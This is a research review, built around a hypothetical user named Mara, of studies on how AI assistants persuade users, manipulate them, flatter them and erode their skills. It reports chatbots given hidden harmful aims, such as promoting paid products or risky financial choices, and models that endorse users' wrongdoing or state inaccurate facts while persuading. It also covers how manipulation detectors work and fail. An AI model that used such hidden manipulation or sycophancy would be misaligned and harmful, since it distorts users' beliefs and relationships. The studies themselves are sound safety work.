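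In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had people in the United States rate their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100, then talk to a model that argued for one of them. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this moved people by "a couple of percentage points", more than he would expect from a campaign advertisement. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* puts the American effect at nearly four points. Scientific American reports more striking results among about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland. According to a summary of the paper, roughly a third of the effect lasted more than a month.

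Accuracy was a problem here too. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, point out that the chatbots' facts were less reliable when they supported right-wing positions. Nature Asia (2025) quotes them as saying this happened even when the chatbots were explicitly told to be truthful. According to the same report, the results may not apply to real campaigns because participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. They may apply even less to Mara, who has no reason to think anyone is trying to persuade her.

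### Hidden aims and help with writing

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) came closer to Mara's situation. In the study, 1,035 people in Britain and the United States asked a chatbot an everyday question, such as whether mental health apps help. Some chatbots had a hidden aim that could harm the user, such as promoting paid products. Others had a hidden aim meant to benefit the user, or no hidden aim. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement, such as the claim that paid mental health tools generally work better than free practices.

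The researchers then applied four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion to the conversations. The methods' scores did not track how much people's beliefs changed. Language models asked to predict the change directly did better, with correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.5, but some consistently overestimated it and others underestimated it. Together with the policy results from Akbulut and colleagues, this is fairly good evidence that counting tactics is a poor way to estimate how much a conversation influences people. The count may still be useful evidence of process harm.

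A writing assistant can change people's opinions without arguing with them, as the biased model did in the social media experiment that Buijsman and colleagues cite. The people who wrote with its help had no argument to rebut, and people may find it hard to doubt a sentence they have just accepted as their own.

The same influence could affect Mara, because the assistant writes her messages to her brother. If a draft calls him selfish and she sends it, she may find it harder to think otherwise. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to write to a relative without AI, with neutral AI suggestions, or with hostile ones, and then asking what they think of the relative. The neutral group matters because writing down a grievance might harden someone's view even without AI.

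### Chatbots that correct false beliefs, and users who resist

The same abilities can help people. In 2024 Costello and colleagues reported that conversations with a chatbot that responded to each person's own version of a conspiracy theory reduced their belief in it. Shen and colleagues cite this work as evidence that AI can change beliefs durably. Under Sharma and colleagues' definition, someone who gives up a false belief in this way becomes less disempowered, as long as the change doesn't distort their values or actions.

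The chatbot may have persuaded people because it seemed more neutral than a human expert. But PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes a later test in which the conversations worked whether or not people recognised the other party as an AI, which makes it more likely that the content persuaded them. Tomaino's experiments did find an advantage for the AI label, but it depended on how much people argued back, and people defending a conspiracy theory may argue back as much with an AI as with a human.

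This evidence is a good reason not to treat every large belief change as harm. But it is not evidence that chatbots generally push people towards the truth, because the researchers chose false beliefs and told the models to argue against them. AI has also persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, in other research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite in their study of expert persuaders.

People don't simply absorb whatever an AI tells them. *What's the Difference?* (2026) studied people who used a voice assistant to help diagnose themselves. Their confidence in their diagnosis rose by 0.96 points on the study's scale when the assistant agreed with them, but fell by only 0.09 points when it disagreed. This is what we would expect if people discount information that contradicts them.

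But the same people's beliefs changed much more after the assistant contradicted them than after it agreed. Some adopted its diagnosis and were about as confident in it as they had been in their own, so their confidence scores barely changed. An assessor who measured only confidence would wrongly conclude that disagreement had almost no effect. The finding about agreement is more worrying for Mara, because an assistant that keeps agreeing with her could make her much surer without giving her any new reason to be.

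### Warning people during the conversation

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, found that a simple remedy, labeling messages as AI-written, didn't make them less persuasive. These labels identify the source of a message without revealing the writer's aims or any flaws in the argument.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested a more informative warning. They asked 488 people to seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing high-risk decisions on someone who wanted help managing money. For about half of them, an interface called DISARM interrupted after the third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, it labelled each manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users could click on a reply to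 highlight the manipulative words and read about the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

People who had the interface moved 3.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, compared with 15.3 points for those without it, a reduction of 78%. They also trusted the chatbot less and saw its advice as more biased. Even so, users offered no resistance in about 40% of their messages and rarely challenged the chatbot's motives directly. Both groups were about 11 points more confident in their answers after the conversation than before it.

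The size of the reduction is encouraging, but three things limit what an assessor can take from it:

- The interface knew the answers. Before each reply, the chatbot recorded which tactic and aim it would use, and DISARM displayed that plan. An operator with something to hide would not supply it.
- A version that worked from the text alone failed in a pilot. Two researchers agreed only moderately about which tactics appeared in 100 replies, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with either of them.
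- Every chatbot in the main experiment was manipulative. The experiment therefore can't show how often a warning would put people off honest advice, or whether a plain notice without the explanations would have worked just as well.

An interface like this might be most useful where someone else can inspect the system prompt. If an auditor found an instruction to promote home care, the app could show Mara a one-line notice without having to detect any tactics. The notice would be correct even if the assistant used only true statements, a case that a detector of manipulative language would probably miss.

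### Belief change as evidence about autonomy

A person can change her mind completely and remain autonomous. If Mara learned that night care costs twice what she had assumed, and so came to favour a care home, the assistant would have helped her think. To show outcome harm, an assessor also needs evidence that the change went against her interests. Experiments seldom provide that evidence, partly because many political questions have no agreed answer and partly because researchers can't ethically cause serious harm to measure it.

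An unchanged belief also doesn't show that someone is thinking for herself. Suppose Mara had started at 85 and stayed there after the assistant agreed with everything she said. Without the assistant, a frank friend might have brought her down to 60. A control group could reveal that difference, but only if the study lasted long enough for friends to influence the participants. Most of these studies measured opinions immediately after a single conversation, so they would miss it.

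Researchers could learn more by telling people how the influence worked and then asking for their opinion again. This would approximate Christman's test of how a desire came about. Smith and colleagues did part of this by revealing the chatbot's hidden aim at the end of their study. Participants then rated its advice lower, and on three of five measures the drop was larger among people who had seen no warnings. But the researchers didn't ask about the belief itself again, so it is unclear how many participants would have returned to their original view.

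An experiment for Mara's case could recruit people with a similar family dispute and divide them into three groups. One would read a council leaflet, another would use an assistant that set out both sides, and the third would use an assistant secretly instructed to favour home care. The researchers would measure participants' opinions and record any messages they sent to their relatives, then tell the third group about the instruction and measure their opinions again. Suppose the third group favoured home care by 15 points more than the second, then dropped 12 points after learning about the instruction. Most of the instruction's effect would then have depended on participants not knowing about it, which is much better evidence against the assistant than the 15-point difference alone.

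## Testing whether users keep their own judgement and skills

Suppose Mara asks what a night carer would cost, and the assistant mistakes a weekly price for a monthly one. An assessor could see whether she notices the mistake while using the assistant, or take the assistant away and ask her to work out the cost alone. Mara might pass one test and fail the other. She may be able to do the sums but still accept the wrong total because it is on the screen, or she may be bad at sums but suspicious enough to ring the care agency.

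### Answering with a wrong suggestion on the screen

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles in which a wrong answer tends to come to mind first. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost ten cents, but it costs five. Their three experiments had 1,372 participants, most of whom could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short, confident explanation either way.

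In the first experiment, with 359 participants, people without the assistant solved 46% of the puzzles. People who could use it solved 71% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, a gain of about 25 percentage points and a loss of about 15. These averages include the nearly half of puzzles where people never opened the chat. When they opened it, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart but missed most of the errors.

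Access to the assistant also made people more confident. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people without it, even though about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow a wrong answer, and people who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to, though these are only correlations.

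### Why accuracy is not enough

Suppose those averages held for an assistant that is right a fraction *p* of the time. Access to it would change people's accuracy by 25*p* − 15(1 − *p*) percentage points. This is positive whenever *p* is above 15/40, or 37.5%, so an assistant that was wrong more often than right could still improve people's scores.

With an assistant that was right 90% of the time, users' accuracy would rise from 46% to 67%. But someone who copied every answer without reading the puzzle would do even better, scoring 90%. A company therefore can't show that its assistant leaves users' judgement intact by showing that they get more answers right. An assessor has to look at what users do when the assistant is wrong.

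Shaw and Nave use such cases to separate two ways of relying on AI. Cognitive offloading means handing a defined mental task to a tool while staying in charge of the reasoning. Cognitive surrender means adopting an AI's answer as your own with little or no scrutiny. Across the three experiments, when people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they accepted its answer 73.2% of the time, which the researchers counted as surrender. They rejected it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, which the researchers counted as offloading. In the remaining 7.1% of cases, they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong.

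The 73.2% probably overstates surrender. The assistant gave the wrong answer that people are already prone to give, and people without AI got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so some who accepted the assistant's answer would have made the same mistake alone. Others may have read the explanation carefully and been fooled. But the measure also leaves out anyone who surrendered to a right answer, because that looks the same as careful agreement.

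Payment and immediate feedback together can help people reject an assistant's wrong answers. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20% for other participants. Because the experiment combined the money with the feedback, we can't tell which of them helped. If it was the feedback, the same approach may not help Mara, because nobody tells her whether the assistant was right about her brother.

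### Saying "I don't know"

Sometimes the best judgement is that one doesn't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments in which 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's kit in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, while declining cost nothing.

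The table gives the share of questions that people declined to answer.

| Experiment | No AI | AI | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI, on request | 36% | 6% | not tested | not tested |
| 1b: recorded AI answers, on request | 44% | 3% | not tested | not tested |
| 2: people also rated their confidence | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: reminder of the payment at each question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
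| 4: AI answer appeared automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

With no money at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right, compared with 9.2% for people with it. Some people with AI must therefore have got questions wrong that they would have got right without it. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without.

People became only slightly more willing to decline to answer when money was at stake. In the third experiment, the rate of declining rose from 2% to 8% with AI and from 32% to 41% without, so the gap between the groups stayed about as wide. The money also led people with AI to ask it less often and get somewhat more answers right (16%, up from 11%). On these figures, they still lost about 6 cents a question on average, when they could have lost nothing by declining every time.

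Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain these results, because the tool was wrong. But whether delegating was sensible depends on what participants knew, and they couldn't have known that the researchers had chosen the questions to make the AI fail. If an assistant has usually been right, people have good reason to ask it and then answer. Newer models got several of the same questions right. The experiments don't show whether people would stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree if the advice were mostly correct, and if they did, that might not be bad.

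The finding is more worrying for questions that no assistant can answer. Mara pastes in a curt message from her brother and asks what he means. He may be angry, or he may have been typing on a bus. The right answer is probably "I don't know", even if the assistant is good at questions about films or council grants. Mara may be less likely to reach that answer after reading a fluent interpretation.

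### The comparison with calculators

People have used calculators for arithmetic for decades, and few would say this took away their autonomy. Hardly anyone checks a calculator's answers, so a lack of scrutiny can't be the only problem with surrender. Shaw and Nave themselves accept that deferring to a better system can be the best policy.

A calculator differs from an assistant in that it is practically always right, so trusting it blindly carries little risk. It also carries out only the step its user has chosen. To find the yearly cost of night care with a calculator, Mara has to know which price to multiply and by how much, and she would notice if the answer came out at £12. An assistant can do the whole task, including deciding what to calculate.

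*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) argues that even though a machine can do fractions, a child who never understands them will struggle with algebra, which builds on them. The same argument applies to giving children calculators too early. But it is easier for schools to decide when pupils can use a calculator in a lesson than to control their use of an AI program on their phones.

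People may also misjudge when an assistant is worth using. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, studied 1,237 American adults using 24 mostly simple tasks, such as naming ten Olympic medallists. One group predicted that AI would save them over a minute per task on average. When another group did the tasks, AI saved no time overall, though it saved about 26 seconds on the harder ones. The tasks felt easier with AI, which is a benefit, but this may lead people to hand over work they could have done just as quickly themselves.

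The comparison with calculators therefore works well for a defined job, such as adding up six months of care invoices. It fails when Mara asks whether her brother is being selfish, because the assistant would then be making the judgement for her.

### Learning with an AI and then losing it

Researchers have to take the AI away to find out what users can do alone. Liu and colleagues did this in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In two of them, participants practised fractions either unaided or with a GPT-5 assistant that would give the full solution if asked. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

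In the first experiment, people who had used the assistant solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% of the control group. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, and weak participants could avoid exclusion by asking the AI. In the second experiment, they screened everyone before the AI became available, and the gap shrank to 6 points (71% against 77%). In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the gap was 13 points (76% against 89%).

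People who had used AI also skipped more of the final problems, which Liu and colleagues interpret as giving up sooner. But in the better-designed fractions experiment, the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance, so the evidence for lost persistence is weaker than the evidence for lower scores. The whole session took about 15 minutes and the researchers tested people immediately, so we don't know whether the effect would wear off by the next day or grow over months of use.

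How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had it said they mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. Both kinds of user had done about equally well before they had the AI. But they chose how to use it, so those who asked for hints may have cared more about learning. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern in a logic-puzzle experiment. People used AI more when access was cheaper, and those who asked for it did worse once it was gone.

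#### Programmers

Skilled adults can also fail to learn. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required an unfamiliar code library, which is ready-made code for other programs to use. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on the library without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, those who had used AI averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who hadn't. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a programmer needs to check what an AI has written. The AI group also didn't finish the tasks significantly faster.

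Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of every session and identified six ways people used the assistant. People who left all of the coding to it took 19.5 minutes and scored 39%. People who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood took 24 minutes and scored 86%. Each pattern describes only a handful of participants, and the more curious ones may have learned more under any conditions. The researchers had told everyone to finish as fast as possible, which is common at work but discourages learning. The average loss is still credible because the researchers assigned the AI at random, and Anthropic, which sells coding assistants, had no commercial reason to want this result.

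#### Mathematics students

Experiments like these are small or short. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. It compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems in which the student has to manipulate a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31.3% among high-school students and 9.0% among middle-school students, with no detectable change among children of about ten.

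On college placement tests, students began to answer word problems faster when they were unsupervised, but not when they were supervised. If they had become quicker at word problems, they should have got faster in both settings.

The researchers then looked at supervised questions on material that students had already covered. By the end of the period, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem had fallen by 25% relative to graph problems. If 60% of students had answered correctly before, a 25% fall in the odds would lower that to about 53%. This result comes from only 6,698 answers, and the fall could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%, which is hard to explain without AI.

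Rismanchian and colleagues inferred AI use from these patterns rather than observing it. Their figures for time spent studying and for test results come from separate datasets, so they can't show that the students who hurried were the ones who forgot. Most of the team works for McGraw Hill, the company behind ALEKS. Even so, their findings fit the experimental evidence. They cite a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised the students' practice scores by 48% but lowered their scores on a later exam, taken without AI, by 17%.

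Averages can hide large differences between learners. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had been on teams at elite contests. Perhaps the best programmers use AI to practise more, while others use it to practise less. The study is observational, so the elite group may differ in other ways.

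### Losing a skill one already has

There is less evidence that AI erodes skills people already have than that it keeps students from learning new ones. The drop in tumour detection that Bengio and colleagues mention comes from a study of colonoscopies in Poland. The AI software in the study marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues looked at procedures that 19 experienced doctors carried out without the software, in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced it. The review *Augmentation or erosion* reports that doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures before and 22.4% after, a relative drop of about a fifth.

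The study was not randomised, and the patients whom doctors examined without AI may have been different once the software was available.

A newer study from Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with similar software. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before they had the software and 27.2% after it was removed, a difference that chance could easily explain. For less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the software. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors showed no lasting gain or loss.

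The Norwegian study is also small and not randomised, and several of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase. For experienced doctors, its results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise in the odds of finding a polyp. The Polish estimate for adenomas was a 31% fall, which is outside that range but also uncertain. Together, the two results are weak evidence that AI erodes doctors' skills, and they give some reason to think any loss is smaller than the Polish figures suggest.

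Newspapers have given far more attention to *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study by Kosmyna and colleagues. They had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help, and recorded their brains' electrical activity. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connections between brain regions while they wrote. Only 18 people returned for a later session, in which the ChatGPT users and the unaided writers swapped methods. Liu and colleagues list the study among earlier work limited by small samples, and other researchers have criticised its analysis of the brain recordings.

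Even a much larger study of this kind would be hard to interpret. People who have help with an essay do less of the work, so lower brain activity at the time is expected and isn't evidence of damage. To show that people had lost an ability, researchers would have to compare how well they write unaided before and after a long period of using AI. An assessor could learn more about Mara by comparing a letter she wrote last year with one she writes today.

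### AI tutors

If handing work to an AI assistant prevents users from learning, an assistant that doesn't do the work for them should help them learn. Companies now sell AI tutors designed this way, and two randomised trials of such tutors, published in 2026, had quite different results.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers used Guided Learning, a feature that leads pupils with questions, in half of their lessons. Results improved by 0.258 standard deviations. Google makes the product, but it registered its study plan in advance, and the estimate includes pupils who never used the feature.

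*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Pupils practised on the website Khan Academy with an AI tutor, Khanmigo, set up to coach them without giving answers. They gained only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what the paper reports for Khan Academy practice without AI, so the tutor probably added very little. Pupils rarely used it. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that a keen pupil could use it as a good tutor, but that most pupils don't.

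Both tutors were meant to make pupils think, so that can't explain the difference. It more likely arose because a teacher in Sierra Leone built the tutor into the lesson, whereas in Tennessee a child who was already behind had to choose to ask it something. The schools, the pupils and the usual quality of teaching also differed greatly. Mara's situation is closer to Tennessee, because even if an assistant had an excellent mode for thinking a problem through, she might have to choose to switch it on at the end of a long day.

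### Designs that ask more of the user

A stricter option is to withhold answers from everyone. In the trial by Bastani and colleagues, a version of the assistant that gave only hints reduced or prevented the loss on the exam. But *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that withholding answers can demotivate weaker learners and make them more dependent on the system, and that users may get round the restriction by opening an ordinary chatbot.

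In a randomised experiment, Maier and colleagues had 704 people practise fractions. Those with an AI assistant got advice on how to approach a problem by default, and the full solution only if they asked. Between problems, some saw a message describing how much help they had requested so far and what that meant for their learning. Others earned more points for a correct answer if they used less help: 10 with no AI or only general guidance, 5 after asking for an intermediate result, and 1 after asking for the full solution.

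The message cut people's odds of asking for a full solution by 53% and raised their odds of solving a problem in the later test without AI by 51%. If people would otherwise have solved 60% of the test problems, the message would raise this to about 69%. The points had no detectable effect on either outcome. The message costs almost nothing and takes no option away. But people knew they were there to practise, and the message may help much less when someone just wants to finish a letter.

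An explanation can help someone understand a correct answer, but it can also make a wrong one more convincing. Maier and colleagues cite research in which explanations from an interactive assistant helped people learn more than answers alone did. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people accepted most of the wrong answers, all of which came with an explanation. Explanations are most useful to readers who already know enough to find any flaws in them.

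Another approach is to make people wait for the AI's suggestion or commit to their own answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). People followed fewer wrong suggestions than when the suggestion and an explanation simply appeared. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, which is a problem for any company that judges its product by users' approval. The experiment measured decisions with the AI present, so it doesn't show whether people kept more of their skills.

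Having to ask for the advice appears to be too small an obstacle to make much difference. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, people said "I don't know" about as rarely when they had to request the AI's answer as when it appeared automatically. Time and attention probably matter more. The programmers who questioned the assistant about its code spent 4.5 minutes longer than those who accepted it, and scored much higher on the quiz. The extra time is worthwhile for a professional who will use the library every week, but may be wasted for someone who needs the code once.

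An assistant could apply these designs selectively. It could give Mara the council's phone number at once, but ask what she wants her brother to understand before it writes her reply to him. That would take her about a minute. She should be able to turn the question off, since an adult is entitled to have a letter written for her, and she would then have chosen that setting herself.

### Which lost skills matter to autonomy

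Losing a skill matters most to autonomy when it leaves a person unable to tell whether the assistant is serving her interests, or unable to decide and act without it on matters she cares about. Other losses can be harmless, as when a navigator forgets how to steer by the stars because she no longer needs to.

The ability to notice errors is the clearest example. If Mara forgets how to calculate a yearly cost but can still see that £12 is absurd, she has lost a convenience, but if she would accept any figure, her plans for her mother depend entirely on the assistant being right. The programmers' weakness at finding faults is similarly troubling, because people who can't find faults in code can't supervise an AI that writes it. Recognising that one doesn't know something is a closely related ability, since it prompts a person to check.

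Skills of moral and personal judgement matter for a different reason. If Mara could no longer think unaided about how much of her own life to give up to look after her mother, she would no longer fully govern that life, even if all the assistant's suggestions were wise. None of the experiments above tests these skills. They test fractions, coding, puzzles and detecting polyps because those tasks have right answers.

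Some losses of skill are serious but not mainly a matter of autonomy. If a doctor misses more growths, the harm falls on her patients. A hospital has good reason to prevent that, but it should assess the loss by its effect on patients, and AI that found more growths overall might still be worth using.

AI companies' usage data are unlikely to reveal any of these losses. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that such data mostly show people using skills they already have, and seldom show whether they are forming new ones. If Mara writes a thoughtful message with the assistant's help, the transcript looks the same whether or not she could have written it alone.

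An assessor would have to test her directly. Ideally, she would stop using the assistant for a week or two first, so that the test didn't just measure the awkwardness of losing a familiar tool. She would then explain her brother's case in terms he would accept, say what would change her mind, and write to him without help. The assessor could compare the results with messages she sent before the three months began. On another day, she would use the assistant again with a few errors planted in its answers, such as a weekly price labelled as monthly, and the assessor would tell her afterwards which they were. If she could put her brother's case fairly and caught the important errors, it would matter much less that the assistant usually wrote her messages. If she could do neither, the assessor would still need evidence of her earlier abilities, because she might never have had these skills.

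## Testing the effects of flattery and emotional attachment

Suppose Mara told her brother that he had abandoned their mother, then asked an AI assistant whether she was wrong to say it. Family quarrels rarely have a right answer, so researchers who study flattery compare the assistant's judgment with other people's, or measure what users want to do about the quarrel after hearing it.

### How often models side with the user

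*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, endorsed something the user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models' average rate was "48% higher", which means 87% if the increase is in percentage points and about 58% if it is relative.

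The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. This selection made the human figure zero, so 51 points is not the usual gap between a model and a person. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of potentially harmful actions, such as lying about when a document was sent.

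The rates for the advice requests and the harmful actions cover only replies that clearly took a side. The typical model did so on 885 of the 3,027 advice requests. Most of the models are also old now, but *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* compared 102 models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time.

### Advice after a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a supportive or critical chatbot, sending it eight messages. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how people who got support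 differed from those who got criticism.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, reply in a warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

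The live chat is closest to Mara's situation and had the smallest effects, but a difference of half a point on a seven-point scale could still matter to someone undecided about apologising. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received support apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism.

In the live chat, people also trusted the supportive chatbot more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Neither a warm style nor the belief that a human had written the reply changed how much it affected people's judgement of the dispute.

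The main weakness is that every participant received either support or disapproval, so the experiment can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as support. Suppose Mara would rate herself at 5 without any advice. If flattery raised her rating to 6 and criticism left it at 5, the gap would be one point. The gap would be the same if flattery did nothing and criticism lowered her rating to 4.

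*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* compared chatbot users with a group that used no AI. Its 1,500 participants made choices such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot that mostly raised points in favour of that choice. Even so, chatbot users who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people in the no-AI group. A more sycophantic version weakened this effect but did not drive people further apart than they were in the no-AI group. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had expected the ordinary chatbot to drive people apart.

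The likely explanation is that even a biased adviser gave people useful information, and that regular users had learned to discount its flattery. This is less reassuring about a family quarrel, because an assistant can give Mara a good deal of new information about investments but has little information about her brother beyond what she has told it.

### Whether the other person drops out of view

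The supportive replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that this may explain people's reluctance to make amends. An assistant that discusses only Mara's exhaustion and good intentions keeps her attention on herself, and earlier research links self-focus with less willingness to put things right. A less sycophantic assistant might point out that her brother is afraid their mother will fall at night. In the experiments, though, the less sycophantic replies also told people they were wrong, so we can't tell whether the other person's perspective or the criticism made people more willing to make amends.

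A later test casts some doubt on the explanation. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 1,099 people discuss a conflict with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI. One conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Perhaps people can still see the other side but feel less need to act on it. It would help to test an assistant that supports the user warmly but always describes the other person's view too.

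General warnings about flattery seem to do little. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested them on 2,610 people in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, by putting a banner above a sycophantic chatbot. One version warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". People who saw it trusted the chatbot slightly less, but they were not detectably less sure of being right or more willing to make amends. A general warning like this leaves Mara to work out which compliments she deserves. DISARM's more specific warnings worked much better.

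### Three weeks of flattery

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues also ran a longer experiment, randomly assigning 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. By the end, people with the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. Feeling understood by the AI seemed to explain this better than feeling more certain did.

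People who used the sycophantic AI were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral AI, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. But they spent no less time with other people. The researchers think that friends compare badly with an AI that seems to understand without effort. In a separate experiment, people who had just used the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand their problem. They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough.

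If the same thing happened to Mara, it could help explain why she stopped asking her friends what they thought. Her friends might be as helpful as before, but explaining the quarrel to them would feel like work. The effects in the experiment were small, though, and nobody knows whether they would grow over three months. The AI in the experiment had no memory of earlier conversations, so an assistant with memory might have a stronger effect.

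In another of these experiments, 54.6% of people preferred to continue with the sycophantic AI when given a choice of all three styles. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* seems to conflict with this result, since its participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. But that chatbot was far more sycophantic than most products on the market, and people who like an agreeable assistant may still find an extremely agreeable one irritating.

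### Attachment in randomised trials

Someone can become attached to an assistant because it is patient and always available, even if it rarely flatters her. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week trial in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI studied this. They randomly assigned 981 participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Participants received $100 for completing the study, according to OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

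None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so this is only a correlation. On average, participants were less lonely at the end than at the start. That isn't good evidence of a benefit, because no group went without a chatbot and lonely people often become less lonely over a month anyway.

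In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the chatbot's behaviour more precisely. They identified a pattern in a model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship, then added or subtracted set amounts of it. This gave them five versions, from cold and formal to very warm, which they randomly assigned to 2,028 British adults for conversations every weekday for four weeks.

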